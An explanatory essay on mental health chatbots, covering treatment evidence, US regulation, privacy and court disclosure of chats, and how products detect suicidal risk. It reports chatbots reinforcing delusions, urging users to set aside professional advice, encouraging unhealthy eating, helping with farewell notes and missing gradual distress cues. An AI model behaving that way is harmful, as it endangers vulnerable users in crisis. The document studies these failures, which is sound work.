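Many people who need mental health care don't get it. Only 48% of Americans who need it receive it, according to Moore and colleagues. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries. They also cite average waits of more than three months. A shortage of therapists is only one cause, since some people don't think they need treatment or prefer to handle their problems alone. A chatbot might reach these people even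 if opening another clinic would not.

Given the trials, a chatbot is probably better than nothing, on average, for mild or moderate depression. This is less clear for casual conversation about feelings. In Kirk and colleagues' research, people who had emotional conversations with an AI for a month ended with about the same emotional health as people who had talked to it once, while a month of political conversations was associated with a slight improvement. The researchers interpret this to mean that the time might have done more good elsewhere.

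The premise also assumes that users would otherwise have had nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot lowers depression scores by two points and therapy would lower them by five. Someone with no other option improves by two points, while someone who skips therapy because of the chatbot ends up three points worse off than they would have been. If 10% of users skip therapy, the average user still benefits by 1.5 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3), and the average effect turns negative only if more than 40% do. So the argument can still hold if some users delay care. But an average is the wrong measure for a woman in the early stages of psychosis, because a few months' delay could do her lasting damage.

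The trials of Kai, ChatMind and Limbic Care can't show how many people would leave a therapist for a chatbot, because they excluded people already in treatment. Some other evidence is worrying. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that 28 days of conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to, even among people who had not chosen to seek emotional support from it. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, quote a chatbot therapist that wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment".

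Institutions can also use a chatbot to replace existing care. Iftikhar and colleagues recount that the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its human helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended it five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating. Callers had previously been able to talk to a person, and the chatbot's advice may well have been worse than no advice at all.

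Critics such as Moore and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace therapists. This is persuasive for someone who has a therapist, but less so for a farm worker with moderate depression who lives three hours from the nearest clinic and can't afford the fee. The 93% that human therapists scored is irrelevant to him. He needs to know whether the chatbot would help more than the other options he has tonight, such as a free workbook or a call to his sister. The Limbic trial suggests that the workbook might help just as much if he actually used it.

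The objection is strong again for people who are both isolated and severely ill. They have the most to gain from care, but researchers usually exclude them from trials, and chatbots' failures with delusions matter most for them. McBain would be comfortable referring people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder to something like Therabot, but not in an emergency. The evidence supports him on depression. There is less evidence for anxiety, and even less for bipolar disorder because Heinz and colleagues excluded people with mania.

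About 22% of US adults and 13% of under-18s have already used chatbots for mental health advice, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

### Where the law draws the line

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

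The Illinois act would prohibit an unsupervised Therabot, but the Swedish arrangement, in which a psychologist checks the AI's written feedback, is more likely to be legal there. The act thereby ensures that someone is accountable. But according to MedCity News (2025), such bans will probably do little because most chatbots carry disclaimers that they don't provide therapy.

Other states have been more permissive. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data. Nevada forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. California's AB 489 also restricts companies' claims about their AI.

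Under US federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not regulate low-risk wellness products, so an app marketed to help users "manage everyday stress" can usually launch without the agency's approval, while one marketed to treat depression may need evidence that it works. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that purpose.

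The FDA's requirements can penalise the more careful companies. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting them. General-purpose assistants, whose makers don't offer them as treatment, stayed on the market.

Whether a chatbot counts as wellness or therapy therefore depends more on what its maker claims than on what happens in the conversation. ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well against depression in Kuta and colleagues' trial, yet a company that sells AI therapy faces restrictions that a company selling a general assistant can avoid. Regulating chatbots by how they are used would close that gap, but regulators would then have to decide when an ordinary conversation becomes treatment.

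## Whether a chatbot can keep a secret

A therapist who learns that a client is having an affair must keep it to herself, and the client can report her to a licensing board if she doesn't. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an affair may expect the same discretion, but "private" can mean several different protections.

Privacy is control over who learns something. A man who writes his diary behind a closed door has privacy. Anonymity hides whose secret it is, as when a caller tells a helpline volunteer about his gambling without giving his name. Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on something learned in a relationship of trust, usually with stated exceptions. A doctor who treats a patient for depression can't mention it to the patient's employer. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of court. If a woman tells her lawyer that she was driving the car,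 a prosecutor generally can't make the lawyer repeat it.

People can have one of these protections without the others. The gambler stays anonymous even if the volunteer gossips about the call. A loyal friend may keep a secret for thirty years and then have to reveal it in court, because the law gives friends no privilege.

A secret keeper must be able to keep what it hears private, have a duty to do so, and be answerable for a leak. Human professionals sometimes fail to meet these conditions. In 2020 a hacker blackmailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of therapy clinics, with notes from its database. The therapists had a duty of secrecy and Vastaamo was answerable, but it had failed to secure the notes. The company that runs a chatbot has to meet all three conditions itself, because the model doesn't control its own logs and can't be sued.

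### What happens to one sentence

Suppose a man with a free account types, "I'm drinking again and my wife doesn't know." His device encrypts the message before sending it to the company's servers, which decrypt it because the model needs the plain text to write a reply. Anthropic also encrypts stored chats. These measures protect him from a thief who intercepts the message or steals a disk, but the company can still decrypt it.

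When a man tells a chatbot that he is struggling with alcohol, the model retains nothing after it replies, but the product saves the exchange in his chat history, where anyone with his unlocked phone can read it. If memory is on, the product may also store a note about his struggle and use it in later chats. His wife might then use his account to plan a dinner party and wonder why it suggests only alcohol-free drinks.

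Software also scans conversations for dangerous or forbidden content. In the first half of the year, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The man's sentence breaks no rule, but a scanner could flag it by mistake, and a person may then read the chat. By default, Anthropic doesn't let employees open conversations unless a user agrees to share a chat as feedback or designated safety staff need to enforce the company's usage policy.

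A secret told to a chatbot may also become training data. Anthropic can train its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and even then it may use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems. Anthropic explains in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that before training, it removes the link to the user's account and lets only a small number of staff see the data. It also recommends caution about sharing health records.

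If the man regrets the message and deletes it, it disappears from his history at once, but copies may last longer. The table gives the periods for personal Claude accounts, from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Data | How long Anthropic may keep it |
| --- | --- |
| A chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days |
| A chat the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity |
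| Feedback such as a thumbs-down, with related data | 5 years |
| A chat that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| The safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic may store the whole conversation when a user rates one reply. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to a cold response about their drinking may therefore cause Anthropic to keep what they disclosed for much longer. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it.

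A court can override a company's retention periods. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats deleted by users who had no part in the lawsuit. The order remained in force until that September.

Chats can also leak by accident. In March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and a title such as "Hiding drinking from wife" would reveal most of the secret.

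### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI has a financial reason to learn about its users that Anthropic mostly lacks. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and was aiming for $2.4 billion in advertising revenue that year, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that under the US privacy policy brought in on 10 September 2026, OpenAI personalises ads for people on its Free and Go plans using their interests and the ads they have already seen, and trains on users' chats unless they opt out.

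The Keyword reports that OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, and that a spokesperson told Adweek the company does not share conversations with advertisers. So a drinks company wouldn't receive the man's sentence. But if OpenAI uses the conversation to choose an ad, the ad can reveal something to anyone looking at his screen. When OpenAI announced its ad test, it said it would match ads to conversations but keep them away from sensitive topics such as mental health. This exclusion protects him only if OpenAI's software detects the topic.

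Anthropic shows no ads in Claude and doesn't sell users' data, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. But it changed its privacy policy for personal accounts on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic may now share personal data with law enforcement or other third parties if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary. The purposes include obeying the law, preventing serious harm to people or property, and dealing with fraud or other illegal activity.

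The earlier policy already let Anthropic disclose data without a court order to assist official investigations or to protect anyone's health and safety. The new clause names law enforcement explicitly and adds serious harm to property.

The July policy also weakens anonymity. Anthropic may ask users to verify their age or identity, which can involve a government ID, a photo or video, and a map of their facial geometry. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the company can require this of some users. A man who signed up under an invented name to write about his drinking might have to identify himself to keep his account.

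In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned users that human reviewers read some chats and that it could keep those chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in most countries, although it said it would exclude subjects such as health and religion. Meta also reserves the right to share information with the police when it believes this is reasonably necessary to deal with illegal activity, according to an extract collected by ConductAtlas.

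Companion apps invite the most intimate disclosures, but their makers are not necessarily more careful with users' data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had no proper legal basis for processing it.

Chatbot companies can keep most of what users tell them private, but are only loosely bound to do so. They set their own exceptions and can change them with little notice. Regulators can punish a company for breaking its privacy promises, but can't hold it to a promise it never made. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission made BetterHelp, an online therapy company, pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private.

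### How chats reach a court

Police often don't need anything from the AI company, because they can search a suspect's phone or laptop. Since January 2026, OpenAI has required US authorities to produce a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of chats, but only a subpoena for other account data (OpenAI, 2026). A judge must approve a warrant, whereas prosecutors can often issue a subpoena themselves.

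OpenAI makes an exception if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is needed to prevent it. Anthropic has a similar exception. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids this or telling them could cause harm. Authorities can ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek legal permission to see it. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company handles requests under Irish law.

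OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, so this is roughly one account in ten million. The count leaves out chats that police find on seized devices and chats that users have to hand over themselves.

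In August 2026, the Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases from the previous two years. TechSpot notes that the real number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies, claiming their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. The boy settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against the fourth. One of his lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome, but that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, without realising where they could end up.

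Confiding in a therapist might not have fully protected the boy either. Patients who sue over harm to their mental health often lose some of the privilege for their therapy records, because the other side is entitled to test the claim. But he could have invoked the privilege, and his therapist could have warned him of its limits.

People's chats can be disclosed in a lawsuit even if they have no part in it. In the copyright litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Even without a name, a message that describes a small town and an unusual job may identify the person.

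### Heppner and the rulings on privilege

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled on whether privilege can cover a suspect's chats with a public AI system, apparently for the first time in the US. The defendant in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He argued that the documents were privileged because they contained information from his lawyers, he had written them in order to talk to his lawyers, and he had later shared them with the lawyers.

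The privilege protects communications between client and lawyer that are confidential and made to give or obtain legal advice. Rakoff held that the documents failed the first requirement because Claude is not a lawyer, and he thought this was enough to settle the claim. He also found that they were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect the chats, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He found the purpose of the chats a closer question, but ruled against the executive on that too, because the lawyers had not told him to use Claude and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Any privileged information the executive had typed into Claude lost its protection, just as if he had told another outsider.

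The executive also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He left open the possibility of protection if the lawyers had directed their client to use Claude, since it might then arguably have counted as their agent.

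For people who confide in chatbots, the most important part of the ruling is about confidentiality. If users can't expect confidentiality because a company has the right to disclose their chats, ordinary consumer chats are unlikely to be confidential in law, whatever they are about. That reasoning may go too far, since email providers reserve similar rights and courts still treat emails between clients and lawyers as privileged. Another judge could reach the same result without that reasoning, simply because Claude is not a lawyer.

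AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs Rakoff's decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a Michigan court instead protected AI-assisted work product. The AI user was representing herself in a civil case, so she had no lawyer to direct her. The court regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, and held that using it did not amount to showing her work to her opponent. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because work-product protection can survive disclosures to outsiders that would end lawyer–client privilege.

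Neither case involved anyone seeking emotional support. US federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, but it covers licensed professionals, so a claim for chats with ChatGPT would probably fail for the same reason as the executive's. A claim for chats with a therapy chatbot that a licensed clinician supervises might have a better chance, if a court treated the chatbot as part of the clinician's practice.

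### What users believe

Many users wrongly believe that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects their conversations with chatbots, according to earlier work cited in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026). HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it does not apply to most chatbots.

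A chatbot's sympathetic manner can encourage a similar mistake. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 US adults who had found a chatbot empathetic. A few (at most five) assumed that the makers of empathetic chatbots would protect their information better. One of them would share more personal details with a chatbot meant for empathy because they assumed its creators made security a high priority.

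Almost all of the 21 participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. Almost all also regarded the empathy as simulated, so they had not mistaken the chatbot for a person. The sample is too small to show how many users expect better protection from an empathetic chatbot, and some other participants raised privacy worries before the researchers asked about privacy.

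Users of companion apps often think about the companion and the company separately. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI, who found it easy to open up to a bot that would not judge them and had no connection to their friends. Many still held some things back from the company. One shared secrets about relationships and sex, but only those in the "medium range". This caution makes sense but is hard to keep up, because the company receives everything users tell the companion.

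Kwesi and colleagues tested which privacy controls make people more willing to confide. They examined 87 chatbot apps, identified nine controls, and recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant imagined a chatbot with one control at a time and rated how much the control would change their willingness to use it.

Participants rated the options to delete a conversation, delete an account or chat without saving anything highest. The odds of a higher rating were 75% lower for processing messages on the user's own device than for deleting a conversation, and 69% lower for opting out of training. These figures are relative, so they don't show that on-device processing puts people off. Many participants didn't understand it, and one thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device.

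Extra login checks seemed as protective as deletion but made people less willing to use the chatbot. One participant said that logging in takes more energy when you're depressed. 59 people, or one in six, believed that no control would really protect them.

These answers concern imagined chatbots, and someone in distress may not look at the settings. Still, the answers suggest that users value deletion most, even though it depends on the company keeping its word, and undervalue on-device processing, which doesn't require that trust. Their preference is understandable, since several worried less about the company than about relatives or friends picking up their phone, and deletion does help with a "snoopy spouse".

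### The case for a privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a podcast in July 2025 that conversations with AI should have legal protection similar to that of conversations with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court accepted the main argument for a therapist's privilege, that therapy works only if patients speak frankly and that they will hold back if a court might hear what they said. Courts lose little evidence by protecting these conversations, because without protection patients would not have made the damaging statements. If confiding in a chatbot also helps people, the same argument seems to apply.

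But many people already confide in chatbots without a privilege. A privilege might therefore do little to make them franker, while depriving courts of statements people would have made anyway. Supporters could reply that users speak freely only because they don't know the law, and will grow more guarded as cases like Heppner become better known. Some of Kwesi and colleagues' participants already worried about courts or the police. Researchers could test this by telling some users about the law and comparing what they disclose with what other users disclose.

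The law professor Ira Robbins objects that every recognised privilege rests on a relationship of trust between people. Rakoff quotes him in Heppner on the need for a licensed professional "who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline". Therapists get their privilege in exchange for accepting training, supervision and a duty of confidentiality. If Congress gave ChatGPT users a privilege and did nothing else, OpenAI could keep their conversations out of court while still training on them and using them to sell ads.

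Legislators could instead grant the privilege only to services that accept a duty of confidentiality, restrict staff access and compensate users for leaks. That would largely address Robbins's concern about duties, though not his view that the relationship must be human. But most of the benefit would come from the new duties, because far more users have reason to worry about staff, hackers and advertisers than about a prosecutor. Legislators could impose those duties without creating a privilege.

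A privilege could also shield companies that are sued over a user's death. The user's chat log is often the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and the family could probably still use it, because privileges normally belong to the client and a dead client's representative can usually waive them. But to show that the company knew about a pattern of dangerous replies, the family would need other users' chats, and the company could invoke the privilege on those users' behalf to withhold them. OpenAI cited its users' privacy when it resisted handing over the 20 million conversations in the copyright case, and a privilege would have strengthened its position.

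Courts would also have trouble deciding what the privilege covered. A single chat might contain grief over a divorce, a recipe and a plan to hide money from the other spouse. Existing privileges don't protect communications meant to further a crime or fraud, so a judge would often have to read the conversation to decide whether it was privileged. A privilege limited to therapy chatbots under a clinician's supervision would be easier to apply and would rest on a professional duty, but it would exclude most of what people confide to chatbots.

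### Chatbots that their makers can't read

Someone can download an open model to a laptop and run it without an internet connection, so that what they type never leaves the machine. This protects them better than any privacy policy, because no company receives the conversation and could leak it or hand it over. It doesn't protect them from a spouse who knows the laptop's password or police who seize it. The documents in Heppner came from a search of the executive's home.

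Models that fit on a personal device are also usually weaker. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, small open models endorsed users' delusions far more often than the leading companies' models did. The gap may narrow as small models improve, but for now someone losing touch with reality who chooses an on-device model for secrecy could get much worse responses.

Encrypted processing is meant to let people use a large model while keeping their messages secret. The end-to-end encryption in messaging apps such as Signal isn't enough, because the model on the company's server has to read the message. In one approach, called confidential computing, the model runs in a sealed part of the server's hardware that even the company's engineers can't inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed statement of which software is running there. It then encrypts the message so that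 only the sealed hardware can read it, and the reply is encrypted too. Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024.

Users of such a system have to trust the hardware and software instead of the discretion of the company's staff, and researchers have broken into supposedly sealed hardware. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it is very slow for large language models.

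Both on-device models and encrypted processing have a drawback that better engineering won't remove. A company that can't read chats can't have staff review a threat, warn anyone or discover that its chatbot is giving hundreds of people the same dangerous reply. A classifier on the user's phone could do part of this work without exposing the conversation, by showing a helpline number or alerting a contact the user chose in advance. But no employee could check whether the alert was a mistake, and users who run their own model can switch the classifier off.

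Whether the secrecy is worth that drawback depends on what the user discloses. A woman who stores the address of her new flat before leaving a violent husband benefits a good deal from a service that nobody else can open, and a company reviewer could do little for her. The choice is harder for someone with suicidal thoughts. People who are afraid to tell a professional might tell a sealed chatbot what they would tell nobody else, but if its replies failed to keep them safe, nobody at the company would know to send help.

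## How products recognise suicidal risk

A company that can read its users' chats still has to work out which users are in danger. Some write "I want to kill myself", which is easy to recognise. Others write that everyone would manage better without them, or mention over several days that they have stopped sleeping, stopped seeing friends and found a new home for their cat.

### Signs, levels and prediction

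According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, people can come to want to die when they feel both like a burden and cut off from others. They may express either feeling without mentioning death. But most of the chatbot users whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed said they confided in a chatbot partly to avoid burdening anyone, so a system that treated every remark about burdening others as a warning sign would often raise false alarms.

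*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes how an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology sorted warning signs by urgency. Threatening suicide, looking for a way to do it, and talking or writing about death call for immediate help. Hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood call for contact with a mental health professional. But the signs vary between people, so a detector that looks only for sadness will miss some people in distress. In one US survey, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women, and an ethnographer found that women in a South Indian community often expressed distress through bodily complaints.

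Many clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts directly, using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, rather than only waiting for signs. In the short screening version, they ask up to six questions. The first five range from whether the person has wished to be dead to whether they have a suicide plan.

| Question | What it asks about | How a chatbot user might put it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wishing to be dead | "I'd be happy not to wake up tomorrow" |
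| 2 | Thoughts of ending one's life | "I've been thinking about killing myself" |
| 3 | Thinking about how | "I keep going over how I'd do it" |
| 4 | Some intention of acting | "I think I might really do it this time" |
| 5 | A plan, and the intention to carry it out | "I've picked the day" |

The sixth question is whether the person has ever attempted suicide or prepared to. Anyone who answers no to the second question skips to this one, because past attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors of suicide. A chatbot usually has no information about either unless the user mentions them.

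The scale gives clinicians a shared way to describe severity, but nobody can predict well who will die by suicide. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

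Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Even fairly good judgement could produce this figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians rate 2,000 of 100,000 patients as high risk, and that 2% of these die by suicide, against 0.3% of the rest. The high-risk patients are almost seven times as likely to die by suicide, yet 294 of the 334 deaths (88%) are among the others, because there are far more of them.

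A chatbot company can try to notice that a user is currently thinking about suicide, which is easier than predicting suicide deaths. The chatbot can often check by asking the user.

### The model, the classifier and the reviewer

The first detector of suicidal risk is the model that writes the replies. It processes each message along with the earlier conversation, and developers train it to recognise danger. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was training its models to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. The model can ask users what they mean, but it also has to respond to their request, which may make it more likely to miss signs of risk.

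A classifier only scores text, and the company chooses the score at which something happens. On Claude.ai, a high enough score brings up the helpline banner. As of February 2026, Google's policy was for Gemini to show crisis resources and stop the conversation when a prompt had a high probability of involving self-harm. Meta supplies a classifier, Llama Guard, which developers who build on its models can choose to use. OpenAI also runs classifiers on ChatGPT's own replies to block those that break its rules. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that some had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

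Human reviewers can weigh an ambiguous message more carefully than software can, but they normally see only the messages that software flags. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature for adults who have named someone to alert. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to decide within an hour whether to send the notification. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

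Detection also depends on how much text a system checks. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she can't sleep and on Wednesday that she has stopped seeing her friends. On Friday she opens a new chat and asks how to rehome her cat. A filter that checks one message at a time would have only the question about the cat to go on, and so would a model limited to the current conversation, because her earlier remarks are in other chats. A system that covers her whole account could connect all three messages, but it would still lack what her sister knows unless the sister contacted the company.

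OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about signs of serious danger in earlier chats. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant involving suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% in long single conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes that could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later chats.

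### Cues that arrive slowly

Peart and colleagues tested whether models respond as well to warning signs that appear gradually as to the same signs presented all at once. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from an almost empty cupboard. The user also makes five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the mildest depression scenario, one remark is an apology for being slow after sleeping badly.

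The researchers put either all five remarks in the 21st message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers had decided how strongly an assistant should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. In more than 7,400 conversations, an AI judge compared the models' replies to the 21st message with the workers' standard.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
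| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 evidently detected some distress in most of the conversations where the remarks were spread out, but did less about it than the support workers wanted. Grok more often seemed to miss the distress altogether. It acknowledged none in 57% of these conversations, compared with 1% when the remarks came together. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, though one accepted a weaker response in one scenario.

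Peart and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on acute crises because a rule for explicit statements of suicidal intent is much easier to write, test and defend in court than a rule for five passing remarks. They also point out that Anthropic instructs Claude in its guidelines to volunteer information the user would want, while OpenAI instructed its models never to override what the user had asked for. Their data can't show whether either explanation is right. None of the remarks stated a plan to die, so the results concern early signs of trouble rather than missed emergencies.

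*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when it tested directly for suicidal ideation. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic ones, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. They scored both groups on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The models got worse as the preceding conversation grew to 200 turns, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 throughout. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

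The decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length. In therapy transcripts, repeating the instructions typically restored 89% of the accuracy that the leading models had lost. This is encouraging for classifiers, because a company can repeat the instructions each time a classifier reads a conversation. When the earlier text was adversarial, repetition restored only 38%.

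Common Sense Media (2025) found similar failures when it tested chatbots with teenagers' accounts, and called the clues the chatbots overlooked "missed breadcrumbs". Its conclusion that chatbots process messages independently isn't literally true, since the models normally receive the earlier conversation with each new message. They can still give too much weight to the latest request, though.

Indirect wording causes trouble even in short exchanges. In one test that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal ideation but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, the risk lay in details that someone would need cultural knowledge to understand. GPT-4o referred to it in 8.3% of replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Part of the problem is the available data, which comes mainly from public forums such as Reddit, whereas people in private conversations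 often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*

Models vary a great deal in how well they recognise suicidal risk. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis, the best met 93.3% and Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%. Clinicians agreed on these criteria only 75.1% of the time, partly because they had not settled whether a reply must name the distress or could acknowledge it in other ways.

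In an example from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts opened with "idk why im here", and the consumer chatbots Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both recognised the risk in their first reply.

DistressBench is entirely in English, as are Peart and colleagues' scenarios, so neither shows how well a model would do with someone writing in Tamil or Polish. In some languages, the usual expressions of despair may be unrecognisable to an English speaker even when translated.

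### The Transluce study

On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an unusually large test of how models respond to people in crisis. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The models dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

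In conversations with simulated users, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't show how often real users get a bad reply.

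Many of the remaining failures occurred when users expressed their distress through a request for help with a practical task. Models would help with a story about suicide even when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few still helped with farewell notes, as ChatGPT eventually did for Sophie Rottenberg. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios. Most people who write fiction about suicide are not in danger, so refusing them all would fail many novelists and bereaved people. Asking writers how they are would burden them much less than a refusal.

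Transluce also compared the versions that developers use with the consumer apps. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. Peart and colleagues tested models without the classifiers and instructions that companies add, but Transluce's comparison suggests that including them might have helped less than one would hope.

### What false flags cost

A company could identify more people at risk by making its classifier more sensitive, but it would also flag more people by mistake. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk in a given week, as in OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

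It correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are right. If *r* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them it catches and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). When *r* is tiny, lowering *f* can greatly increase this share. In this example, cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 wrong flags, and about 57% of all flags are then right.

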